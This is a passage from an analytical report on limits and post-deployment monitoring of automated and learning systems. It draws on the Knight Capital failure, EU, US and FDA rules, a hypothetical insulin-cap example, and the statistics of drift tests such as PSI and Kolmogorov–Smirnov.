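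Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on. The function originally counted completed trades and stopped when they filled the customer's order. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

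When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders regardless of how many had already been filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in some stocks and $3.15 billion of short positions in others.

Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router. Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router, such as comparing them with incoming orders. One price control covered the router's orders, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the market opened.

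The account where the unexplained trades collected had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over those 45 minutes, so an automatic block at $2 million would have acted almost at once. Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions without their limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

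Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this also activated the old function on those servers. Returning to an earlier version is a standard fallback for learning systems too, and the plan for the hospital score includes it. Reverting is safe only if someone has checked that the earlier version still works in current conditions.

Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. Its assessment largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found that this did not certify that the controls complied. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement in its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither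 admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight had no hard limit at the point where it needed one, so the case is poor evidence against hard limits. It does much more to show that a firm can have a legal duty, an inventory of controls and a signature, and still have a limit that blocks nothing.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

Recent supervisory reviews suggest that the basic controls are now common. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade on their own account. All ten had adequate controls on orders before trading, and many blocked orders that broke a limit from leaving the firm's internal gateway. The weaknesses were in how firms managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for them, some compliance staff barely understood how they worked, and some firms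 tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. In response to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that it had asked two of the firms for formal attestations of progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

The finding is encouraging but limited. The FCA describes reviewing self-assessments, supporting documents and data, and holding follow-up meetings, but does not mention sending test orders through the controls. A review of documents is the kind of check that would most likely have missed Knight's failure.

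After a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined order controls across the EU in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls, but that practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Under the briefing, which is not binding, a trader must not be able to override a hard limit at the desk or get round it by splitting a large order into small ones. A firm may also set a "soft block" at a lower level, which triggers a warning that the trader can dismiss.

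ESMA also regards limits on individual child orders as insufficient. It expects firms to limit the customer's original order as well, and to catch loops in the algorithm by checking the running total of child orders against that order. Knight's router had such a loop, and every child order could have passed a size limit while the total grew by billions. ESMA wants firms whose trading signals come from reinforcement learning or other advanced AI to consider the risks of those signals when they set the limits.

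A limit can also be enforceable but too loose. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, a summary of findings by the US brokers' self-regulatory body, reports that firms set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and did not document why they thought them reasonable. These firms would have passed an inspection that checked only whether a threshold existed.

### An insulin cap after the patient changes

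A well-chosen limit can also become unsafe as conditions change. For this reason, the EU regulation requires trading firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits as prices and liquidity change. The problem is easier to see with a learned controller that sets insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes. Insulin lowers blood glucose, which should normally stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and too large a dose can be fatal.

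Suppose a checker allows no insulin below 180 mg/dL and at most three units above it. It also blocks a second dose until the first has worn off. The patient's insulin sensitivity is the amount by which one unit lowers glucose. These figures are invented and ignore meals and exercise during the dose:

| | Original sensitivity | After sensitivity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in glucose per unit | 30 mg/dL | 45 mg/dL |
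| Fall after three units | 90 mg/dL | 135 mg/dL |
| Result when starting from 180 | 90 mg/dL | 45 mg/dL |
| Largest dose that keeps glucose at 70 or above | 3.7 units | 2.4 units |

At the patient's original insulin sensitivity, the cap protects against any dose the controller might propose. Then the patient loses weight or recovers from an infection, and sensitivity rises by half. The checker still works as before, but it now passes a three-unit dose that lowers glucose to a dangerous 45 mg/dL. This concept drift has invalidated both the limit and what the controller learned.

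A cap of two units would be safe at both sensitivities, but it would correct high readings less at the original one. Two units would lower a reading of 300 mg/dL only to 240, whereas three would lower it to 210. Two units would also be too many if sensitivity rose to 60 mg/dL per unit.

The waiting rule matters as much as the cap because insulin acts over hours, so glucose may still read 180 soon after a dose. Without the rule, the controller could give three units twice, and at the original sensitivity those six units would be enough to lower glucose by 180. A dose limit has to count insulin that is still active, for the same reason that ESMA wants firms to add up child orders.

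The fallback has limits as well. A pump can withhold insulin but can't remove it. If glucose is 120 mg/dL with two units of insulin still active, and sensitivity has risen to 45 mg/dL per unit, glucose is heading for 30 mg/dL. The pump can't stop that fall, so the patient has to eat. Withholding insulin for too long is also dangerous in type 1 diabetes, so the pump can't safely stay off indefinitely.

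In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied a related problem in simulation. They trained eight algorithms designed to respect safety constraints, using one simulated patient for each type of diabetes and age group, then tested them on unseen patients. For seven of the algorithms, the share of time with glucose in the target range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, from 83–89% to 74–78%. The eighth performed badly on all patients. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test. If a commercial system were trained on thousands, its performance would probably fall less.

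They then added a shield with fixed thresholds for glucose and active insulin, which often gave worse results than no shield. It responded to high glucose with large corrections that pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, so glucose swung up and down. A cap that only refuses doses would not overshoot in this way, but fallbacks that act aggressively on fixed assumptions can do harm.

Another shield did better. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each likely action, using a model that adapts to that patient's recent readings, and discourages actions whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the true limit. For some algorithms, the shield raised time in range by as much as 14 percentage points in simulated type 2 patients with pumps. In type 1 patients, the effect ranged from almost nothing to 8 points.

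Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of their shield. Let ε be the safety margin and α the probability that the forecast overestimates glucose by more than ε at some point in the forecast period. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, true glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee no longer assumes a fixed sensitivity, but it does assume that forecast errors stay within a known bound. A change unlike anything in the recent readings can break that assumption, and they give unannounced meals and acute stress as examples. The shield they tested is less strict than the one in the proof. It makes risky actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it suspends its forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80.

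The guarantee covers each forecast separately, so the risk of failure grows with the number of forecasts. With α at 1% and a new two-hour forecast 84 times a week, the chance of at least one failure in a week could reach 57% if the errors were independent. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) addresses both difficulties with a shield that estimates unknown quantities during use and tracks the remaining "safety budget". This is probably a better design than a fixed cap for a patient whose sensitivity varies. But the checker now also makes estimates from data, so an inspector has to verify its estimation method as well as its limits, and it loses some of the simplicity that was a reason to use a separate checker.

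### Harms that no single action reveals

Some harms can't be written as a limit on individual actions. Suppose the hospital score flags 88% of deteriorating patients under 65 but only 76% of older ones. The score is permitted to flag or not flag any patient. When it doesn't flag an 80-year-old, a checker can't tell whether that is an error because the outcome hasn't happened yet, and a checker that could tell would make the score unnecessary.

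There is also no safe fallback output. Silence harms a patient who is deteriorating, while alerts for all 50 patients a day would make it hard to spot the one that matters on an average day. The checker could count alerts by age group and force more for older patients, but equal alert rates do not mean equal error rates. Older patients may deteriorate more often, and extra alerts for the wrong patients would not reduce the number of missed cases.

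Trading rules address a similar problem through a separate duty. A trader can manipulate a market through a pattern of orders even if each order is within the limits on price and size. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to monitor all their orders and trades with an automated surveillance system. The system must be able to replay past activity and produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if staff do part of the work by hand.

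## Duties to monitor, with prescribed tests or firms' own plans

EU trading law sets a deadline for surveillance alerts to reach staff. Laws on monitoring learning systems are much less specific. They generally require a firm to monitor its system and document how, but let the firm choose what to measure and how much change to tolerate. Researchers disagree about whether firms should make these choices.

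### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The EU's main monitoring duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, they must set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. For as long as an AI system is in use, they must actively collect and analyse data that show whether it still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

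Where relevant, the analysis must include interaction with other AI systems. In CERRE's example of four connected systems for surgical patients, the provider of System A would therefore have a reason to find out how the other systems use its risk ratings.

The provider of the hospital score would have trouble getting the data, because the outcomes are in the hospital's records. Article 72 allows deployers to supply data but does not itself oblige them to. According to a guideline by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), deployers' duties centre on reporting incidents and abnormal behaviour to the provider. If the score's sensitivity fell from 85% to 79% over a year, the nurses might see nothing to report. The provider would therefore need a contract that entitles it to the outcome data.

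The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The original Act, shown with the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72*, required the European Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template and a list of what each plan must include. The amended Act instead calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. An implementing act is binding, so its list could have required every provider to state a metric and a threshold. Providers can depart from guidance, although an inspector might ask them why.

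Makers of medical devices and certain other products can avoid writing a second monitoring plan by adding the missing elements to the one that product safety law already requires, if the result protects people equally well. Financial institutions have the same option for some of their high-risk systems.

The political agreement to postpone the rules on high-risk systems has become law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original deadline of 2 August. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

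| High-risk systems | Rules apply from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services | 2 December 2027 | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Systems in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 | The hospital score, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment |

Cuatrecasas describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III. The monitoring duty is in Article 72, which is part of Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it could already apply. It would have little effect yet, because Chapter III determines which systems are high-risk and contains the requirements that providers must monitor. In practice, providers of stand-alone systems should have the Commission's template about three months before their rules begin.

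### A supervisor's advice on writing the plan

AESIA's non-binding guideline shows what a plan might contain. AESIA wrote it before the amendment and intends to update it. The provider chooses indicators based on its risk assessment, and software records them. Staff receive automatic alerts and can search the records. The plan also covers periodic manual tests, incident reports, communication with users, training and adaptation to change. AESIA recommends an independent assessment where possible.

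An indicator consists of a measurement, an acceptable range and an explanation of what a value outside the range could mean. The provider sets the range. AESIA's examples include these:

| Indicator | Example of an acceptable range | When staff can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a prediction | 0.2 to 2.5 seconds | Continuously |
| Average length of text inputs | 1 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) | Continuously |
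| Share of wrong predictions | 0% to 10% | Once outcomes are known |
| Recall, another name for sensitivity | 80% to 100% | Once outcomes are known |

Average input length is a simple measure of data drift. In AESIA's example the average is 6.8 tokens, but the acceptable range would let it rise to 60 without an alert, even though the system would then be handling very different text. Another example would cause frequent alerts, because AESIA gives 70 to 99 mg/dL as the acceptable range for glucose readings from an insulin pump, and people with type 1 diabetes can normally go up to 180. AESIA offers these figures as illustrations, but a provider could copy either range into a plan that contained everything on AESIA's list.

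The guideline is more useful when outcomes become known late or not at all. A company that uses AI to recommend promotions cannot observe how a rejected employee would have done in the new job. AESIA suggests human resources staff assess a control sample of employees by hand, so the company can compare their decisions with the system's. This measures agreement with people who may also be wrong, but it is better than no comparison.

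AESIA also wants providers to keep past test results. Suppose a system must be at least 98% accurate and scores 99.8%, 99.6% and 99.2% in successive tests. It passes every test, but the provider can see that its accuracy is falling only by comparing the results.

### Bank models after SR 11-7

US bank supervisors have issued guidance on monitoring models for much longer. From 2011 the main document was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

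The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes sound practice as checking whether each model still performs as expected when the bank's products, clients, data or market conditions change, and comparing the model's outputs with what later happened, such as which borrowers defaulted. If the results keep falling outside the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

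The agencies also recommend "effective challenge", which is critical review of the model by experts with enough independence and standing to force a change. Banks should also monitor the models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code. By the same standard, the hospital would run its own checks on the purchased score instead of relying on the provider's reports.

The guidance is not enforceable. The agencies have said they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. The OCC has said it will issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including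 generative and agentic AI.

| | EU Article 72 | AESIA's guideline | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Advisory | Advisory |
| Metric | Provider chooses | Provider chooses, starting from a suggested list | Bank chooses |
| Threshold | None required | Provider sets a range | Bank sets its own |
| Statistical test with a stated error rate | None | None | None |
| Response to poor results | Corrective or preventive action as needed | Alert, investigation and incident report | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment, if warranted |

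### Medical devices and the 9% figure

FDA has moved towards firms' own plans too. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes a 2025 draft guidance in which FDA advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after sale, because models can be particularly sensitive to changes in their inputs. Manufacturers must already report serious injuries and malfunctions, but only after someone has noticed them.

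In September 2025, FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift and respond to it. The comment period ran until 1 December 2025. FDA presented the request as a basis for discussion, so it did not add a monitoring duty.

It is hard to tell how many manufacturers already have a plan. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They cite a scoping review, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024, of public FDA documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. The reviewers found prospective studies for post-market surveillance for 62 of the devices (9.0%).

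Such a study follows patients from a set starting point, and a manufacturer could monitor its device without one. The figure therefore counts studies in public documents, not monitoring plans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that most devices cleared up to July 2023 had no study design or timing in either the public summary or a peer-reviewed article. A manufacturer may well have a monitoring plan that these documents omit, and a study they include may have ended years ago. The share of devices that someone actively monitors could therefore be higher or lower than 9%.

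The same study found that 5.8% of the devices had been recalled and 5.2% had adverse events reported after sale. Both rates were lower than for other devices that reached the market by the same route. This is mildly reassuring, but a score that gradually misses more patients may never lead to a report.

### A sequence of statistical tests

Dolin and colleagues object that monitoring in hospitals is mostly manual, sporadic and reactive, and would replace it with hypothesis tests. Such a test begins with a null hypothesis, which is kept unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. The designer sets the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and works out how many cases the test needs for a good chance of detecting a change that matters. An inspector with the same data can repeat the test and should get the same result.

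The first test checks whether the data have changed. If p₀ is the distribution of the data before release and p₁ is the distribution now, the hypotheses are:

H₀: p₀ = p₁
H₁: p₀ ≠ p₁

Staff don't need outcomes to look for covariate shift, because they compare only the inputs. Concept drift is harder to test for, because standard tests can't directly compare the relation between inputs and outcomes. Dolin and colleagues would first check whether the frequency of outcomes has changed. If neither that frequency nor the inputs have changed, a change in the joint pattern of inputs and outcomes points to concept drift.

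If the data have changed, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a margin, τ. With M₀ and M₁ again standing for performance before release and now, the hypotheses are:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ
H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Someone has to choose the margin for each use, so even a law that prescribed this test would leave an important number open.

The third step is to find the worst-affected patients. Staff search all groups G of at least r patients for the one with the largest loss, M₀(G) − M₁(G). They can then collect more outcomes for that group and recalibrate the model. The minimum size excludes groups of two or three patients, but a search through hundreds of groups will still find some large losses by chance. Dolin and colleagues list reliably identifying affected groups as an open problem.

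An average can also hide a decline in one group of patients, so that no search for the problem begins. Suppose one in ten deteriorating patients at the hospital is over 80, and the score's sensitivity for them falls from 85% to 60%. Overall sensitivity falls by only 2.5 points, which is within a five-point margin. Dolin and colleagues therefore suggest also testing whether the pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across patients has changed, even if the total is stable.

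Testing the inputs first saves effort, but it is risky if staff run the other tests only after an input alarm. In the earlier example of faster sepsis treatment, no input alarm would sound, so the hospital would never test performance. The concept drift test would help, but it requires outcomes, and a hospital that has outcomes can measure sensitivity directly.

Labels are scarce, so Dolin and colleagues also look for ways to use fewer. One is to label only the most informative cases, and another is to use a substitute that arrives earlier, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They warn that substitutes can become less reliable over time, so a hospital would have to monitor them too.

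### Who bears the cost of too little data

In the performance test, the null hypothesis is that the system is still acceptable, so a shortage of data favours the provider. Suppose the hospital score flagged 170 of the 200 reference patients who deteriorated, and another 90 patients deteriorate over the next 90 days. The table shows three possible results with a margin of five points. Each end of the range is a one-sided 95% limit.

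| Patients flagged, out of 90 | Measured loss | Range for the true loss | Do the data show a loss above 5 points? | Do the data show a loss below 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | −0.6 points | −7.9 to 6.8 | No | No |
| 66 | 11.7 points | 2.9 to 20.4 | No | No |
| 60 | 18.3 points | 9.2 to 27.5 | Yes | No |

If the score flags 66 patients, it still passes, even though the measured loss is more than twice the margin. A pass shows only that the data have not proved an excessive loss, so Dolin and colleagues go too far in describing this kind of test as particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance.

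To demonstrate sustained performance, the provider would have to reverse the hypotheses and show that the loss is below five points. The sample change plan for the hospital score applies this standard to updates, and *Beyond P-Values* proposes a similar one for monitoring. But as the first row shows, a score that works as well as ever would fail after 90 days because too few patients had deteriorated. A law that prescribes a test therefore has to specify whether a system with too little evidence stays in use.

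The tests also assume that the cases within each period are independent draws from one distribution. If patients arrive in related clusters, the true false alarm rate may be well above the stated 5%. Dolin and colleagues compare the tests with conformal prediction, which attaches a set of plausible outcomes to each prediction and can signal a shift when those sets grow. They object that conformal prediction requires cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, while hospital patients treated at the same time or site often resemble one another. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own tests, because independence is a stronger condition than exchangeability.

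They also consider Bayesian change-point detection, which keeps updating the probability that a change has occurred. It can estimate when the change happened, but not which patients it affects, and it needs starting assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify. Hypothesis tests have the practical advantage that a regulator can write the margin and the error rates into a rule.

### The case for firms' own plans

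Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) that AI law should require each firm to identify its risks, write a plan to control them, monitor the results, document what it does and keep the plan up to date. Regulators already use this approach, called management-based regulation, for food safety and chemical plants. Coglianese and Crum oppose building AI regulation around guardrails, a term they use for legal rules that set in advance how a firm must build a system or what results it must achieve. They don't object to behavioural guardrails that firms choose for themselves, and expect firms to install some.

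They argue that a fixed rule works if the products are reasonably alike and regulators understand how they cause harm. AI systems differ in design, training data and use, they change quickly, and developers know more about them than regulators do. A single rule for all of them will therefore miss some harms and prevent some improvements.

A model banned from using race as an input could still discriminate, because it could pick up the same pattern from postcodes. The ban could also stop developers from checking whether their model discriminates. These problems are a strong argument against rules on design but a weaker one against tests of results, because a limit on the difference in error rates between racial groups would apply whichever inputs the model used.

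Coglianese and Crum reply that the relevant results are often too numerous, too hard to define or too difficult for an outsider to monitor. That is a serious problem for a chatbot, but much less so for the hospital score, which has one task and a recorded outcome. Coglianese and Crum accept in a footnote that systems with narrow, well-defined tasks could face performance tests. They give the example of AI-assisted car brakes, which could take the same test as any other braking system.

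This concession removes much of the conflict with Dolin and colleagues, whose proposal covers predictive models and excludes generative ones. But the brake example doesn't account for differences between hospitals. Every car can take the brake test on the same track before sale, whereas a monitoring test uses the patients who happen to arrive at each hospital, so two hospitals could get different results from the same score. The performance test can be standard, but each hospital may need its own reference data and margin.

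Coglianese and Crum would also allow some specific rules alongside firms' plans. A regulator might require chatbots to give crisis line details when a user asks about self-harm. For systems with a poor record, it might demand more frequent monitoring, publish more of the test results, or approve the firm's plan and review it periodically. These stricter measures would bring their approach close to FDA's treatment of a change control plan.

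### Whether required plans reduce harm

The leash in the title stands for continuous human oversight, and one of Coglianese and Crum's examples shows how that oversight can fail. In 2018, a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not settle on what she was. The person in the car, whose job was to take over if the system failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. That is plausible, but assigning a person to supervise the car did not prevent the death, just as a signed certificate did not protect Knight Capital.

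Results from other industries are more encouraging. Coglianese and Crum cite Bennear (2007), who found lower toxic air pollution in US states that require pollution prevention planning, and Minor and Parrett (2017), who found fewer foodborne illnesses after firms had to adopt food safety plans. As Coglianese and Crum describe them, these studies support having a planning duty over having none, but do not show that plans work better than prescribed tests.

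It is uncertain how well the results carry over to AI. A food plant can build its plan around hazards it understands, such as bacteria that survive undercooking, but the provider of a learning system may not know which change in a hospital's data will cause the next failure. That could make a flexible plan more valuable than a fixed test, but it also makes a poor plan harder for a regulator to recognise.

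### How mature monitoring practice is

Rao and colleagues studied the state of monitoring through three workshops in April and May 2025. Participants included experts from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 from universities and industry. At the same time, the team reviewed published work, starting with 23 papers and reaching 87 by following citations and collecting suggestions from participants. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by type of monitoring and type of problem, and the team sorted extracts from the papers in the same way.

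They concluded that best practices, validated methods and even a shared vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants reported a lack of trusted standards and were unsure what to measure. They asked how to set baselines and thresholds, and how to tell when a model has become stale. Some did not know what should happen after a monitor finds an anomaly. These gaps affect most of what an enforceable requirement needs.

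The report lists problems but does not show how common each one is. It concentrates on generative AI, where a correct answer is often harder to define than it is for a hospital score. Its points about missing outcomes and the difficulty of detecting drift draw partly on Dolin and colleagues, so its agreement with them is not fully independent evidence.

Monitoring practice is still immature, which is a reason not to write one detailed test into law for every system. But it also weakens the case for leaving everything to firms, since a firm that doesn't know what to measure is unlikely to write a good plan. Participants gave other reasons to doubt firms' own plans, including the cost of monitoring, pressure to release products quickly and weak incentives to report incidents.

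They also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people aim for it. This could happen under either approach. If the rule for the hospital score covered only sensitivity, the provider could meet it by lowering the cut-off and sending alerts for far more patients. The rule would also need to limit false alerts, as the sample change plan for the score does.

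### Requiring a plan to contain a test

The law could require every firm to answer the same questions in its plan but allow the answers to differ. For the hospital score, the provider would have to specify each part of an enforceable requirement, from the metric to the required response. It would also have to state the number of outcomes needed, the acceptable error rates and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. A regulator or independent assessor could reject a margin of 15 points as too loose. For the promotion system, the plan might specify AESIA's control sample and a maximum difference in selection rates between groups.

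This would keep most of the flexibility that Coglianese and Crum want, since the provider would still propose the numbers. It would also give an inspector something to recalculate, as Dolin and colleagues want. The Commission could build these questions into its template for Article 72, but if it put them in guidance, they would only be recommendations. For medical devices, FDA could ask for the answers when a manufacturer applies to sell the product.

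If the provider had to state the number of outcomes, the problem with a 90-day test would be clear before the score went into use. The provider could then propose a wider margin, a longer period or data from more hospitals. With 900 events from ten similar hospitals and no change in measured sensitivity, the upper limit on the loss of sensitivity would be about 4.6 points, just inside the margin. The pooled figure could still hide a serious fault at one hospital, so each would need its own check, with a wider margin or a longer wait for results.

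## Whether data shift can be detected without constant false alarms

The hospital needs months of outcomes to check the score's sensitivity, but it has each patient's 14 inputs as soon as the score runs, so staff can compare the day's inputs with the reference data every evening. But a day's 50 patients never exactly match the 10,000 in the reference data, even when nothing at the hospital has changed. A test has to separate this ordinary variation from a real shift, and checking 14 inputs daily means about 5,100 tests a year, each of which could raise a false alarm.

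### Four tests on inputs

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide an input such as blood pressure into bins and compare each bin's share of new patients, qᵢ, with its share of reference patients, pᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The total is zero when the shares are identical, and every difference adds to it. If each of ten bins holds 10% of the reference patients, then on a day with 50 patients, about five should fall in each bin. If by chance eight fall in one bin and two in another, those two bins alone add 0.08.

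The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of patients at or below x. The test finds the largest gap between the two groups:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

Suppose half the reference patients have a systolic blood pressure of 125 or less, but 72% of today's patients do. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is then at least 0.22. With 50 new patients, chance produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5% of the time, so the test signals a shift.

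Both tests examine one input at a time. They would miss a change in which a fast heart rate and low blood pressure occur together more often while each input keeps its usual distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It uses a similarity function k, which equals 1 for two identical patients and falls towards 0 as their readings differ more:

MMD² = average k(new, new′) + average k(ref, ref′) − 2 × average k(new, ref)

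If both groups come from the same distribution, patients resemble the other group as much as their own, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To set the alarm level, software repeatedly shuffles patients between the groups and records how large MMD becomes by chance.

The fourth method trains a classifier to tell new patients from old ones, using half of each group for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 25 new and 25 old patients in the test half, it must classify at least 32 of the 50 correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level. This method can detect complicated changes, but training uses up half of a small batch.

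### PSI thresholds and sample size

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) reports that many bank supervisors require a bank's current customers to resemble the population on which it developed its model. Banks usually judge this with thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) that Lewis published in 1994. A value below 0.10 requires no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. Some monitoring systems use a single alarm level of 0.2. None of these thresholds depends on how many cases the bank has.

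They ought to. When nothing has changed, PSI behaves approximately like this:

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

Here n is the number of new cases, m the number of reference cases and B the number of bins. The last term is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average is B − 1. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, credit the result to Yurdakul and Naranjo (2020). For one input at the hospital, with 50 new cases, 10,000 reference cases and ten bins, the formula gives an average of (1/50 + 1/10,000) × 9, or 0.18. An unchanged hospital would therefore be near the alarm level of 0.2 on most days and cross it on about a third of all days.

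| New patients in the batch | Average PSI with no shift | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Chance of exceeding 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.09 | Below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Practically zero |

The formula is less accurate for small batches. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least five expected cases in every bin and at least 400 cases in each group. The hospital's daily batch only just meets the first condition and falls far short of the second. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with 50 cases, ten equal bins and no shift, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of trials. The formula predicts a false-alarm rate of about 19%.

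Empty bins also cause a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. With 50 patients and ten equal bins, a given input has at least one empty bin on about one day in 20. Software can skip the bin, so that it adds nothing to PSI, or replace the zero with a small number. If it uses 0.0001, that one bin adds 0.69, which is enough to set off an alarm. Two firms could therefore apply the same threshold to the same patients and only one of them get an alarm.

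Fixed thresholds have the opposite fault when there are many cases, because they can miss real shifts. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) reports a million simulations without a shift at each sample size tested, from 1,000 to 1 million, and PSI never crossed even 0.1. But PSI can also stay below 0.1 when there is a real shift. If one bin's share falls from 10% to 5% and another's rises from 10% to 15%, PSI is 0.055 however many customers the bank has. With 1,000 cases and no shift, PSI exceeds 0.017 only 5% of the time, so 0.055 would be clear evidence of a shift.

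Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. With ten bins and 500 cases, the measured value almost never reached 0.25. This is partly by design, because 0.1 is only the threshold for investigation on Lewis's scale. But with 50 cases, the measured value for the same shift crossed 0.25 in 55% of trials, so the recommended action depended mainly on sample size.

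PSI also depends on the choice of bins. In another example from du Pisanie and Visagie, the shares of ten bins alternate between 5% and 15% instead of all being 10%. PSI is 0.275, which would be high enough to require a new model. If the bank merges neighbouring bins into five pairs, each pair holds the expected 20% and PSI is zero.

Adjusting the threshold to the sample size keeps a single test's false alarm rate constant. With a million cases, though, such a test will flag differences too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether the shift exceeds a stated tolerance, such as a change of five percentage points in any bin's share. This is a better basis for a rule, because doctors or bank managers can discuss a five-point change more easily than a PSI of 0.2. Small batches remain a problem. In a day's batch of 50 patients, a 10% share has a standard error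 of about four points, so random variation is nearly as large as the tolerance.

### Fourteen inputs, checked every day

A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate is suitable for one test on one occasion. If the hospital runs 14 independent tests each day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, so staff would investigate false alarms on about half of all days. Real inputs such as heart rate and blood pressure often move together, so the false alarms would fall on fewer days, but they would still average 0.7 a day.

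The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests. For 14 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 ÷ 14, or 0.36%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%, whether or not the inputs are related. That could still mean false alarms on about 18 days a year. To limit the chance to 5% for the whole year, the hospital would have to divide by all 5,110 tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.001% for each test.

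A stricter threshold also misses more real shifts. Suppose one input's average moves by a quarter of its standard deviation, and the hospital tests the averages. The table gives the chance that one round of tests detects the shift. For the last row, the hospital tests either every day or every ten days.

| Permitted false alarms | Using one day's 50 patients | Using ten days' 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
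| 5% for each test | 42% | Over 99% |
| 5% for each round of 14 tests | 12% | Over 99% |
| 5% for the whole year | 0.4% | 94% |

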